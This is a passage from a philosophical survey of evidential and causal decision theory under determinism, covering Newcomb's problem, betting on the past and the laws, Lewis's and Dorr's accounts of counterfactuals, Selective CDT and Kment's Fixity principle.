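A friend who knows only what is in the opaque box can still compare one-boxing with two-boxing, because a predictor who is right 99% of the time might have made a mistake. But Kment thinks it is never a mistake to prefer the advice of someone who knows everything that your decision doesn't affect. If determinism is true, that person can't compare the two options, because what they know already settles which one you will choose.

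### "Why aren't you rich?"

Lewis replied to this taunt that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Wells makes the same point in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a variant he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts a million in the opaque box if she judges that you have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets a million. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets a thousand. Blue is richer but wastes $1,000 every month by leaving the second box. Wells thinks that one-boxers are in Blue's position, with some feature of their brains in place of eye colour.

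Evidentialists agree that Blue should take both boxes, because he knows his own eye colour and his choice therefore gives him no further evidence about the million. In the standard Newcomb problem you have no such knowledge, and evidentialists think this is why the wealth of one-boxers matters there.

The disagreement is about whom to compare. According to Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, Ahmed compares people who have the same evidence when they choose, and among them one-boxers do better. Schwarz compares people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box, and finds that two-boxers do better by $1,000. He admits he can't justify his comparison without begging the question, and he thinks Ahmed can't either.

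Causal decision theorists also have cases where evidentialists end up poorer. Schwarz takes one from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox whatever the predictor says, since that bet wins more and loses less. But Red Sox bettors lose an average of 70 cents per bet, while Yankees bettors gain 70 cents. Ahmed replies that, given what the predictor has told you, the Red Sox bet has the better foreseeable return. Schwarz objects that this way of defining "foreseeable" already assumes EDT.

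Wells describes a more elaborate case in which, he argues, evidentialists do worse even though everyone has the same opportunities. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He distinguishes four decision problems that Wells might have in mind and argues that evidentialists do at least as well in all of them.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) challenges Lewis's claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. Jones can press one of two buttons on a machine: M, which pays nothing by itself, or O, which pays $1,000. A neurosurgeon called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a state that always comes before a choice of M. If the chip detects it, Black reprograms the machine so that both buttons pay an extra million. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million,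 because he could have pressed M and Black had made it impossible to press M without getting the million.

The argument relies on the popular view that, in cases devised by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person like Black removes someone's alternatives merely by being ready to intervene. A two-boxer can reject that view. Determinism doesn't help Ahmed either, since it gives people who think it rules out alternatives a reason to deny that Jones could have pressed M.

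Lewis's answer is harder to accept in "Betting on the past". He would have to say that people who keep their hands down pass up $10, and that people who raise them avoid losing $10. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, about one two-boxer in a hundred leaves with $1,001,000, so some people do take the opportunity that one-boxers supposedly waste. But in "Betting on the past", nobody ever wins $10 by raising a hand. A causal decision theorist can consistently call this an opportunity only if an opportunity can be something that nobody could take without a law of nature being broken.

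### Acts that are only symptoms

A long-standing objection to EDT is that it treats symptoms as causes. Suppose smoking is harmless, and smokers get cancer more often only because a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Susan enjoys smoking. Giving it up wouldn't protect her, but lighting a cigarette seems to be evidence that she has the lesion. So EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, which is bad advice.

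Ahmed responds with the "tickle defence". The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by making them want to, and Susan can tell whether she wants to. Suppose 60% of people who crave cigarettes have the lesion, compared with 5% of people who don't. If Susan has the craving, her credence that she has the lesion should be 60% whether or not she smokes. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so according to EDT she should smoke.

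The defence assumes that the lesion works only through Susan's beliefs and desires, and that she knows what these are. If the lesion also affects how she reasons about her decision, smoking may still be evidence of cancer and EDT may still recommend abstaining. The evidentialist then has to accept that advice and treat the case as another Newcomb problem. Ahmed thinks such cases are rare. Schwarz reports that the only realistic ones Ahmed admits are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the other person thinks as you do, your cooperation is evidence that she will cooperate too. EDT then recommends cooperating, which isn't obviously wrong.

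The tickle defence can't make EDT agree with CDT in "Betting on the past". However well you know your own desires, the position of your hand settles whether P is true, so it remains evidence about P until you know what you will do. But this tight connection also weakens the comparison with smoking. Some smokers don't have the lesion, and Susan can reasonably hope to be one of them. If you raise your hand hoping that P is true, you are hoping for something you know never happens.

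A two-boxer could accept this and still take both boxes whenever the predictor might be wrong. She would use the dominance argument only when the laws allow each of her options in each state of the world. Two-box would then be false, because D and H together rule out keeping your hand down, but her advice about the original two boxes wouldn't change. The evidentialist has to appeal to the fact that one-boxers end up richer to argue her out of that advice.

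## Whether the past or the laws vary with the choice

Unlike evidentialists, causal decision theorists who use counterfactuals need to know what would have happened if you had chosen differently. In a deterministic world, their answer determines whether they have to give up Bet or Two-box.

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out the difficulty with an example about blinking. Suppose you had blinked one more time than you did while reading the previous sentence. In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws together entail that you didn't. Dorr's argument has three plausible premises:

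1. If you had blinked once more, some early stretch of history would still have been exactly as it was.
2. If you had blinked once more, the laws of nature would all still have been true.
3. Whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true.
4. So if determinism is true and you had blinked once more, you would not have blinked once more.

The conclusion is absurd, and Dorr knows of nobody who accepts it. Counterfactuals make sense even in deterministic worlds, since we can easily work out which dominoes would fall in a world we know to be deterministic. Premise 3 may have exceptions when you suppose something impossible, such as that you are a poached egg, but an extra blink is possible. Some philosophers hope to keep both premise 1 and premise 2, either by using impossible worlds or by revising how counterfactuals work, as Gallow does in *Causal Counterfactuals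 without Miracles or Backtracking*. Everyone else has to reject one of the two.

### Lewis's small miracles

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, rejects premise 2 because we usually reason as if the past would have been the same whatever we did now. Suppose Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so you could also argue that if Jim asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. This second argument is called backtracking because it revises the past to fit a supposed change in the present. Lewis grants that backtracking can be appropriate for a while in some conversations, but he thinks we soon go back to holding the past fixed.

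On Lewis's theory, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible worlds that are most similar to ours among those where its antecedent holds. So he needs a measure of similarity that gives the right answers, and he looks for it in an example about Richard Nixon. In a deterministic world, Nixon has a button that would launch every missile automatically, and he never presses it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Lewis compares four kinds of world in which he does press it:

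- History is exactly the same until shortly before the button is pressed. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, in breach of the actual laws, and the war follows.
- The actual laws hold throughout, and the past is different all the way back.
- The extra neurons fire, but a second small breach stops the signal in the wire. There is no war, although Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and a tape has recorded the click.
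- The extra neurons fire, and then a huge number of further breaches stop the signal and remove the fingerprints, the click and every other trace, so that the future is exactly the same too.

Worlds of the first kind have to be the most similar to ours if the war is to be what would have happened. Lewis therefore gives the most weight to avoiding large, widespread miracles, then to matching our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then to avoiding small miracles. On this ranking, one small miracle is acceptable if it allows an exact match of the whole past. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, even when the difference is between peace and nuclear war.

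A miracle in this sense breaks the laws of our world but not those of the world where it happens. Lewis holds that a law is at least a regularity without exceptions, so a world in which the extra neurons fire must have different laws from ours. The difference in laws matters a great deal if you are betting on the laws, though hardly at all if you want to know about the missiles.

Lewis holds the past fixed except for a short transition period just before the supposed event. The transition is needed because, if a match is lying a foot from the striking surface and you suppose that someone strikes it at noon, the match needs some time to get there.

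Lewis's measure probably does not always favour the actual past. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that it fails to make the past independent of the present in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. A causal decision theorist could respond by stipulating that the past stays fixed, as in a simpler analysis that Lewis considered. Lewis thought this too rigid because it rules out exceptions such as time travel, but those exceptions don't arise in Elga's two betting cases.

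### Why denying the laws always looks better

Ahmed's 2013 paper *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* uses small miracles to argue that CDT gives bad advice about betting on the laws. The central claim is that "If I endorsed D, I would be right" entails "If I denied D, I would be right." In Elga's version of the case, you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. The steps below follow the short proof that Kment gives:

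1. Suppose that if you raised your hand, you would be right. Then D is true in the closest worlds where you raise it.
2. Those worlds have the same distant past as ours. Call the complete state of our world in 1900 S.
3. D is deterministic, so all worlds where S and D are both true have the same history. You raise your hand in some of them, so you raise it in all of them.
4. Now take the closest worlds where you keep your hand down. They have the same distant past too, so S is true in them.
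5. If D were also true in them, you would be raising your hand there, by step 3. You aren't, so D is false in them.
6. So if you kept your hand down, you would be denying something false, and you would be right.

The entailment doesn't hold in the other direction, because D might be false whatever you do, and then only denying it would be right. Given the entailment, your credence that you would be right if you denied D must be at least as high as your credence that you would be right if you endorsed it. Those credences are the values CDT gives the options, since being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0. So CDT never ranks endorsing D above denying it, and ranks it lower if you have any credence that D is false whatever you do, which means that Bet fails however good your evidence for D is.

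The size of the gap is easy to calculate. Say your credence in D is 0.9, your choice is no evidence about D, and if D is false it would be false whatever you did. The values then depend on how likely you think you are to endorse D:

| Your credence that you will endorse D | Value of endorsing | Value of denying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Denying D is always better by 0.1, which is your credence that D is false. In the bottom row you are sure you will deny D and 90% sure you will be wrong. Dorr says that someone in this position would be disappointed to find herself denying D, but would still think endorsing it would be worse.

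*Decision-making under determinism* gives an example of how she might explain herself. A group of scientists give their opinions on a deterministic theory, and raising an arm signals that the theory is false. You believe the theory but follow CDT, so you raise your arm. A colleague who kept their arm down asks whether you accept the theory, given all the evidence. You reply that you do, but that the theory would have been false if you hadn't raised your arm, so you had no choice but to signal something false. You add that your colleague should be grateful, because your raised arm made their signal true. As Schwarz says, this will hardly satisfy the colleague.

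Dorr argues that a similar problem arises in everyday life. Frank has devoted his career to defending a true deterministic law, L. If any departure from what actually happened would have needed a miracle, then putting a glass of water on Frank's lectern would have made his whole career a mistake. On the same view, whenever Frank did something foolish, he could be glad he did it instead of regretting it, because otherwise his career would have been a mistake.

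The effects on Frank's decisions are worse. Suppose he cares more about the success of his career than about anything else at stake, and that he has always bought ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house. He expects to buy ten more today, so he believes that L would probably be false if he didn't, and CDT tells him to buy them. Nancy, who has spent her career arguing against L, has the opposite problem. Once Frank convinces her that L is true, she wishes it weren't, so CDT favours whichever option she is least confident she will take. As soon as she leans towards one, the other looks better, and she can't settle on either.

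Lewis's view gives the wrong advice about D even to someone who only wants to say what is true when a colleague asks, which is a common desire. A defender of Lewis therefore can't answer the objection just by saying that Frank and Nancy are unusual in caring so much about the laws.

### Can your choice influence the laws?

One defence of this advice is that your choice influences which laws hold. Elga reports that Adam Bales, who defends CDT against a wide range of objections in *Decision and Dependence*, has some sympathy for this idea if a Humean account of laws is correct. On Lewis's version, the laws are the regularities in the summary of everything that happens that best combines simplicity with informativeness. They don't force anything to happen. Your raised hand is one of the things they summarise, so you could have some influence over which summary is best, as a batsman has some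 influence over his team's average.

If this is right, nobody who understood the laws of nature could be certain that her choice had no influence on D, and "Betting on the laws" would be impossible as Elga describes it. But the defence makes the advice only slightly less strange. If someone's 90% confidence in D is well founded, then nine times out of ten when she denies D, it is true and her denial has not made it false. Dorr also doesn't think that the judgment about Frank depends on an anti-Humean view. Because L is simple and powerful, it seems wrong that a glass of water would have made it false, and Humeans say these same features make L a law.

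The other defence separates causal from counterfactual dependence. In ordinary cases, one can occur without the other. *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives the example of an assassin who knows that an equally skilled backup will shoot if he doesn't. His shot causes the victim's death, but the victim would have died anyway. Only the second fact seems to matter when he is deciding whether to shoot.

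In Christopher Hitchcock's work, Elga finds a decision theory based on counterfactual dependence instead of causation. Someone who holds this theory can admit that your hand has no causal influence on the laws and still reject Bet, because the laws would have been different if you had moved your hand differently. The theory might not deserve to be called "causal", although Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, notes that the earliest versions of CDT used counterfactuals and barely mentioned causation.

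This defence is consistent, but it gives no reason to prefer miracles to a different past. If something can depend counterfactually on your choice without being caused by it, the state of the world in 1900 could just as well depend on your choice in that way.

### Letting the past be slightly different

The opposite approach keeps the laws and rejects premise 1. Jonathan Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* considers an early version, which bans miracles from the closest worlds and so rules out the worlds where a miracle in the wire saves us from Nixon's war. Dorr defends an approach of this kind and argues that it is much less radical than it sounds.

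Lewis had two complaints about worlds with a different past. He thought that we know too little to work out what would happen in them, and that small differences in the distant past would grow into large ones. If a few particles had been elsewhere in 1900, perhaps Nixon would never have been born.

Dorr accepts that small differences tend to grow, but replies that you can always start with smaller ones. In our best deterministic theories, the state of the world at a later time depends continuously on its initial state. So however small a difference from our world you allow, and however long a period you consider, every initial state close enough to the actual one will keep the world within that limit for the whole period. This works as long as the past is finite.

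Dorr argues that you very likely do something different in some of these worlds, because small differences grow. Whenever someone spins a roulette wheel, then for every other number the ball could have landed on, there is a lawful world that matches ours extremely closely until the spin and in which the ball lands on that number. Scientists successfully treat the firing of a neuron as a matter of chance, which suggests that tiny differences in its surroundings also determine whether it fires. So there should be lawful worlds that match ours closely until a few seconds ago and in which your neurons fire in whatever pattern an extra blink requires.

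This part of the argument depends on a conjecture in statistical mechanics, the theory that explains how things like gases behave by averaging over their particles. A macrostate is a set of exact states that agree about large-scale quantities such as temperature and pressure. According to the conjecture, once you know the present macrostate, you learn almost nothing more about future macrostates from past ones. If so, considering only worlds with a past like ours leaves nearly as much variety in what happens next. Dorr doesn't expect a proof soon, but the conjecture underlies many equations that have turned out to be extremely accurate.

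So if you had blinked once more, 1900 would have been different, but only in microscopic details. Napoleon would still have lost at Waterloo. This preserves almost all of our everyday judgments about the past, and it differs from the kind of backtracking on which Jim's quarrel would not have happened.

One objection is that if the past depends on your choice, your choice causes the past. Dorr replies that Lewis also needs some dependence of this kind, since if someone had struck a match at noon, it would have been moving just before noon. A theory could avoid this dependence by holding all of history fixed until the last moment. But then someone who was in the kitchen until noon would have teleported into their car if they had started driving at noon. If dependence over a second isn't backward causation, Dorr sees no reason why dependence over a century should be.

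David Albert and Barry Loewer also keep the laws and let the past vary, but they hold less of the past fixed. According to Dorr, they hold fixed only the macrostate at the relevant time and the "Past Hypothesis", which roughly specifies the universe's initial macrostate. They use statistical mechanics to assign probabilities to everything else. Their approach avoids building a difference between past and future into the meaning of counterfactuals. Elga lists Douglas Kutach's entropy theory of counterfactuals as another approach based on statistical mechanics.

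The drawback of the theory is that it lets past events depend on present choices if those events left no large-scale traces. Suppose Atlantis existed but every trace of it has vanished. Nothing in the present macrostate or the Past Hypothesis makes Atlantis likely, so the theory gives a high probability to "If I had raised my arm, Atlantis would never have existed." Dorr avoids this result by holding fixed the approximate course of history up to some time before the choice, as well as the present macrostate.

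### Keeping Bet and losing Two-box

If the laws stay the same whatever you do, supposing that you deny D doesn't make D less likely, so you should endorse D, as Bet requires. It also follows that the colleague with the lowered arm has no grounds for complaint and that a glass of water can't ruin Frank's career.

In "Newcomb on the past", H (worth M to you) is about the state of the world in 1900, which Dorr lets vary with your choice. If D is true, H would be true if you raised your hand and false if you kept it down (worth T). Assuming that your hand makes no difference to H if D is false:

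U(hand up) − U(hand down) = M × Cr(D) − T

Your credence in D is above 1/2, so raising your hand is better whenever M is at least twice T, and Two-box is false. By the same reasoning, in Ahmed's "Betting on the past" you should keep your hand down and win a dollar. Ahmed thought the only way to save CDT from "Betting on the laws" was to modify it in a way that implies that determinism rules out free choice. Dorr's theory doesn't imply this, though Ahmed would say that it isn't really CDT.

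To explain why losing Two-box is tolerable, Elga borrows Dorr's character Lavinia. She has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with L, entail that no glass of water is on her lectern during a certain debate. On Dorr's view, she would have been wrong if someone had put a glass there. This is much easier to accept than the same claim about Frank, because Lavinia chose to stake her career on what happens to a particular lectern. Dorr thinks the contrast reflects a real difference between laws and the past. Deterministic laws are probably simple enough for someone to believe and care about. A fact about the early universe that determines where a glass will be is far too complicated for anyone to state in physical terms, so Lavinia can only pick it out by mentioning the glass.

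Your desire for H in "Newcomb on the past" resembles Lavinia's. You want the atoms in 1900 to have been arranged in one of the ways that lead to your raising your hand, but you don't care where any particular atom was. A follower of Dorr can say that someone with such an eccentric desire has made its satisfaction depend on whether she raises her hand, and shouldn't be surprised if she has to raise it. But the desire's eccentricity doesn't show that the dominance argument is invalid.

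In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz prefers Dorr's version of CDT to EDT but isn't happy with it. If you do what you dislike with your hand so that H will have been true, nothing good happens as a result. You didn't bring H about, so we couldn't praise you for that, and you have given up something you enjoy. A large part of CDT's appeal is the idea that you should choose acts for their good results. Dorr would say that the appeal lies elsewhere. People defending two-boxing naturally say that they would get $1,000 more if they took both boxes, which is a counterfactual rather than a claim about causes.

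### Taking both boxes in the ordinary problem

That defence works only if the counterfactual is true in the ordinary Newcomb problem, even though the past can vary. It is true if the predictor is a good psychologist who interviewed you yesterday. If you had chosen differently, yesterday would have differed only in microscopic details. The psychologist would have met the same person, made the same prediction and put the same amount in the opaque box, so you should take both boxes.

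Suppose the predictor is a machine that scans every particle in your body and calculates what you will do. The machine measures just the sort of details that would have been different if you had chosen differently. But Dorr has a way to hold the contents of the box fixed even here, which he develops using an example about a comet. Suppose everyone in the presidential line of succession was in Washington yesterday. It seems that if a big comet had hit the city, the United States would have been left without a president. But the laws of nature don't allow a comet to swerve into Washington at the last minute. It would have been on a different course for weeks or years, and astronomers would have seen it coming and ordered an evacuation. Dorr replies that we can still hold fixed what the astronomers saw, because the laws allow freak arrangements of air molecules to deflect the comet's light whenever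 the astronomers look.

Similarly, you can hold fixed what is in the opaque box as long as the laws allow the predictor to make a mistake. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, so the laws do allow mistakes. Two-boxing fails only if the laws guarantee a correct prediction, just as they guarantee that H matches your hand if D is true.

You may not be sure which kind of predictor you face. Let r be your credence that the laws leave no room for a mistake. If they don't, one-boxing gets you $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets you $1,000. If they do, two-boxing gets you $1,000 more. So the expected advantage of one-boxing is:

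999,000r − 1,000(1 − r) = 1,000,000r − 1,000

This is positive if r is more than 0.001. A follower of Dorr who thinks there is even a 1% chance that the prediction is guaranteed to be correct should take one box, whereas Lewis would take both.

Dorr's view also has consequences for cases without a predictor. In a universe that began perfectly mirror-symmetric, with laws that preserve the symmetry, you would have a mirror counterpart somewhere, and neither of you could affect the other. Dorr is inclined to hold the initial symmetry fixed along with the laws, because the symmetry is a simple truth about the past. On this view, if you had acted differently, your counterpart would have too. Cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma with your counterpart would then be rational under a counterfactual decision theory, as it is under EDT. Kment thinks such counterfactuals about mirror counterparts are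 false, and takes this as a reason to distrust the intuitions about Frank's glass of water. Dorr trusts our judgments about Frank, who could exist in a world much like ours, more than our judgments about a mirror universe.

### Kment's bet against backtracking

Kment argues that keeping the laws fixed leads to the same kind of mistake as keeping the past fixed. In "Law-Bet2", you are certain that determinism is true and that you can't affect the past or the laws. You bet on P2, the proposition that the laws of nature, combined with the state of the universe at noon yesterday in the actual world, necessitate that you keep your hand down. As in "Betting on the past", raising your hand wins $10 if P2 is true and loses $1 if it is false, while keeping it down wins $1 if P2 is true and loses $10 if it is false.

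If you keep your hand down, P2 is true and you win $1. On Dorr's view, if you had raised your hand, the laws would have been the same and the state of the universe at noon yesterday would have been slightly different. But P2 is about the state that actually obtained, and that state, combined with the same laws, still necessitates that you keep your hand down. So P2 would still have been true, and you would have won $10.

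If you raise your hand, P2 is false and you lose $1. By the same reasoning, you would have lost $10 by keeping it down. Raising your hand therefore looks $9 better whether P2 is true or false. Yet everyone who raises a hand loses $1, and everyone who keeps it down wins $1.

Ahmed's bet is a problem for Lewis because it is about the actual laws, which Lewis lets vary, and Kment's is a problem for Dorr because it is about the actual past, which Dorr lets vary. Schwarz's complaint about the phrase "the actual laws" also applies to "the actual world" in P2, but it is harder to avoid in Kment's bet. Elga avoided it by naming a particular theory, but nobody could replace "the state of the universe at noon yesterday" with a description of where every particle was. Dorr can therefore question our judgment about "Law-Bet2" more easily than Lewis can question our judgment about "Betting on the laws".

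*Decision-making under determinism* contains a case that doesn't need the word "actual", put here in terms of D and H. You are confident that D is true, and God has told you that H is true. You can raise your hand to affirm H or keep it down to deny H, and you only want to tell the truth. If affirming H would be right, then denying it would be right too, because with D held fixed, H would have been false if you had kept your hand down. This is Ahmed's entailment with the past and the laws swapped. On Dorr's theory, you should deny H if you are almost certain that the world is deterministic and give some credence to worlds where H is false whatever you do.

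How bad this advice is depends on whether you are surer of D or of H, which God told you. If you keep your hand down, D and H can't both be true. If you are surer of D, H is probably false, and denying it is sensible. If you are surer of H, you will be denying something that is almost certainly true, which is as bad as what Lewis's theory tells you to do about D.

Dorr can't blame eccentric values here, because you only want to tell the truth. The case is strange because of your evidence. Without help from God, the only practical way to find out that H is true is to be confident of D and then see your hand go up.

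## Leaving out outcomes that cannot happen

In "Betting on the past", followers of Lewis raise their hands for the sake of $10 that nobody ever wins, and in "Law-Bet2" followers of Dorr do the same. They know they won't collect the money, but they count it anyway because of what they think would have happened if they had chosen differently. Sandgren and Williamson have proposed a theory that keeps causal reasoning for ordinary decisions but gives no weight to outcomes like this, and so has Kment. Elga classes both theories as hybrids that exclude "unreachable" possibilities, and both theories reject Two-box.

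### Simone's bet

Simone is certain that the universe follows deterministic laws. Someone offers her a bet on a proposition about the past, and her credence in the proposition is 0.99. Accepting the bet wins her a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses her $10 if it is false. Refusing gets her nothing either way. But she knows that the proposition, together with the laws of nature, entails that she refuses.

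CDT values accepting at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90 and refusing at 0. But Simone can't win the car unless a law of nature fails, because the proposition is true only if she refuses. If she accepts, it is false and she loses $10.

Sandgren and Williamson grant that "If I accepted, I would win a car" may well be true, but deny that this gives Simone a reason to accept. What an option would lead to matters because we want to know whether the option is a means to something we want. Simone is certain that facts she cannot influence rule out her both accepting and winning, so accepting in the hope of a car is wishful thinking. The claim is only about which outcomes deserve weight when she decides. She may still be able to accept in some sense, as many philosophers who reconcile free will with determinism would say.

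A stubborn causal decision theorist could say that Simone should take the bet, but would then have to explain why it is sensible to take a bet that can pay off only if a law of nature fails. Sandgren and Williamson add that if the theorist were right, causal decision theory would need no repair to deal with determinism.

### Selective CDT

Their own repair is Selective Causal Decision Theory, or Selective CDT, which uses Lewis's dependency hypotheses and has three steps:

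1. For each option, cross out the dependency hypotheses under which taking that option would break a law of nature.
2. Renormalise your credences in the remaining hypotheses for that option, which means scaling them up in proportion until they add up to 1.
3. Use these credences to calculate the option's causal expected utility, and choose an option with the highest result. If you have crossed out every hypothesis for an option, you may not choose it.

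If X is the proposition that one of the hypotheses crossed out for option A is true, the value of A is:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K | not X) × u(A & K)

In "Betting on the past", P is the proposition that the past and the laws necessitate that you keep your hand down. Raising your hand while P is true would break a law, so you cross out the $10 gain, which leaves raising your hand worth −$1. Keeping your hand down while P is false would also break a law, so you cross out the $10 loss, which leaves keeping it down worth $1. Neither value depends on your original credence in P.

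Ordinary CDT can't get this result by adjusting its credences. Selective CDT can ignore a single cell of the table, but ordinary CDT uses the same credence in a dependency hypothesis for every option, so it can ignore an outcome only by giving the whole column zero weight.

The same procedure makes Two-box false. Suppose you are certain of D in "Newcomb on the past". You cross out the outcomes where you keep your hand down and H is true, and those where you raise it and H is false. Raising your hand is then worth M and keeping it down is worth T, so you should raise it whenever M is the bigger prize. If you are not certain of D, keeping your hand down while H is true might not break any law, and whether you cross out that outcome depends on how finely you divide the dependency hypotheses.

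In the ordinary Newcomb problem, someone who believes in determinism doesn't know which of the four outcomes would break a law of nature, so she excludes none of them. Their weights in her calculation don't change, and two-boxing still comes out $1,000 ahead.

Breaking a law may not be the only reason to leave out an outcome. An oracle might tell you that you won't survive tomorrow's battle, or you might believe that God has foreordained that you lose a bet. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether you should then ignore the outcomes in which you survive or win. They also leave open whether you must be certain that an outcome would break a law to ignore it, or whether high credence or knowledge is enough.

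### Cases where the past settles only part of the choice

The past might rule out one option and leave you a choice among the rest. In "Partial determination", you choose between X, Y and Z, and you know that the past and the laws of nature rule out exactly one of them.

| | X is impossible | Y is impossible | Z is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Take Y | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take Z | 10 | 10 | 0 |

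If you think the three possibilities are equally likely, CDT values X at 33.3 and the others at 6.7 each, so it recommends X. But the prize of 100 is available only if X is impossible, so everyone who takes X gets nothing. Selective CDT crosses out the cells on the diagonal. X is then worth 0, while Y and Z are worth 10 each, so it permits either.

The theory's advice can also differ between two people who both think the past has settled their choice. In another of Sandgren and Williamson's cases, the lawful outcomes are a sure gain of $100 from one option and either a loss of $100 or a gain of $200 from the other, a gamble. Barbara is practically certain that the gamble would lose, and Ian is practically certain that it would win. Under selective CDT, Barbara should take the sure gain and Ian should gamble. The gamble is the better choice if, leaving aside the states that rule out gambling,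 your credence that the gamble wins is above 2/3.

### Is it evidential decision theory in disguise?

Selective CDT gives the same values as EDT in "Betting on the past". You leave out the $10 outcome because raising your hand is incompatible with P, which looks a lot like treating your raised hand as evidence against P.

Sandgren and Williamson answer that you decide which outcomes to cross out by consulting your unconditional beliefs about what the laws allow, not your credence in the outcome given that you take the option. You leave out the $10 because it is futile to try to get it. Once you have settled which outcomes to include, you ignore what your choice is evidence of, just as an ordinary causal decision theorist does.

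We can test this answer with their case "Uncertain of determinism". You must take one of two bets. The past may settle that you take the first, settle that you take the second, or leave your choice open.

| | Settled: you take the second bet | Settled: you take the first bet | Neither is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $10 | −$1 | $10 |
| Second bet | $2 | −$10 | −$10 |

Suppose that your credences in the three columns are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and that if neither bet is settled, you think there is only a 5% chance that you will take the first. The theories then value the bets as follows:

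| | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 8.90 | −0.40 |
| EDT | −0.48 | 0.73 |
| Selective CDT | 4.50 | 0.67 |

According to EDT, you should take the second bet, because taking the first would be strong evidence that the past had made you take it and that you were about to lose a dollar. Selective CDT leaves that evidence out: for the first bet, it removes only the impossible $10 in the first column and keeps your credence evenly divided between the other two. So it differs from EDT in its advice as well as its motivation, at least when some of the possibilities leave you a choice.

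Ahmed's remaining objection is that a causal theory can't leave these outcomes out. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a causal decision theorist uses counterfactual reasoning to calculate expected utility, but may first use other kinds of reasoning to decide which outcomes to include. This reply is fair if a theory counts as causal because it agrees with CDT in ordinary cases. However, Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that the theory can recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem.

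### Holding fixed what your decision doesn't affect

Kment goes further and questions whether you should choose the option with the best effects. In the case "Button", a button on your desk will disappear at 8 p.m. If anyone presses a button today, a Department of World Improvement will make the world better tomorrow morning. Only the first press counts. You are certain that Mary will press her own button shortly after 8, whatever you do, and you don't care who causes the improvement.

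Pressing your button would cause the world to improve, but it is no better than not pressing, since the world will improve anyway. A theory on which you should cause good outcomes would wrongly favor pressing, because you cause the improvement only if you press. Counterfactual versions of CDT get this case right, because the world would improve whichever you did, but they fail in Ahmed's cases. Kment therefore doubts that any version of the idea works.

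On the alternative account, causal beliefs matter because they tell you what to hold fixed. The central principle is called Fixity:

*If you are certain that something is a fact and that your decision doesn't causally affect it, you should remain certain of it when you suppose that you take any of your options.*

An unaffected fact is any truth that your decision doesn't causally affect and that is distinct from the options themselves. Without time travel or anything like it, the unaffected facts include the laws of nature, everything about the past, and some facts about the future, such as that Mary will press her button. Fixity therefore implies that pressing and not pressing are equally good in "Button".

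In "Betting on the past", you are certain that P is true if you keep your hand down and false if you raise it, because this follows from facts about the past and the laws. Fixity requires you to stay certain of this whichever option you suppose you take. You must therefore suppose that P is false when you suppose that you raise your hand, and that P is true when you suppose that you keep it down, so raising it is worth −1 and keeping it down is worth 1. Lewis's view violates Fixity because the closest world where you raise your hand may be one where P is still true.

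Kment's notion of an unaffected fact has to distinguish between propositions that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. In a deterministic world, the laws together with yesterday's complete state hold in the same possible worlds as the laws together with tomorrow's complete state. Kment counts only the first combination as unaffected, because tomorrow's state may include effects of your decision. Anyone who thinks that propositions true in all the same worlds are the same proposition has to reject this distinction.

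Fixity doesn't conflict with Elga's second result about D and H, because it applies only to what you are certain of. If you are uncertain of a fact about the past, your credence in it can still rise or fall when you suppose an option.

Kment holds that worlds you have ruled out are irrelevant to every decision. McNamara isn't sure of this and thinks that which worlds matter depends on context. The disagreement makes no difference to Ahmed's cases, because McNamara's theory handles them without using worlds you have ruled out.

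### Expected real value

Kment turns Fixity into a way of scoring options by using the better-informed friend, who here shares your values and knows every unaffected fact. If she can see what each option would lead to, you should want to give each option the value she gives it. You don't know what she knows, so you estimate that value as best you can.

Kment calls the value she would give an option its real value. This is the value of the outcome in worlds where you take the option and every unaffected fact is as it actually is. Let b be a background state, meaning a complete specification of the unaffected facts. The option's expected real value is:

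ERV(A) = Σ Cr(b) × V(A & b)

This works as long as every option is compatible with every background state you think is possible. An option that the past and the laws of nature rule out has no real value.

One response is to substitute a world where you take the option and the unaffected facts are as similar as possible. This leads back to ordinary counterfactual CDT and its problems. Kment instead estimates the option's real value by assuming it has one. Similarly, if you aren't sure whether a colleague has a brother, you can estimate the brother's height only by assuming he exists.

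Call an option open if it is compatible with all the unaffected facts, including the laws. The score then becomes:

U(A) = Σ Cr(b | A is open) × V(A & b)

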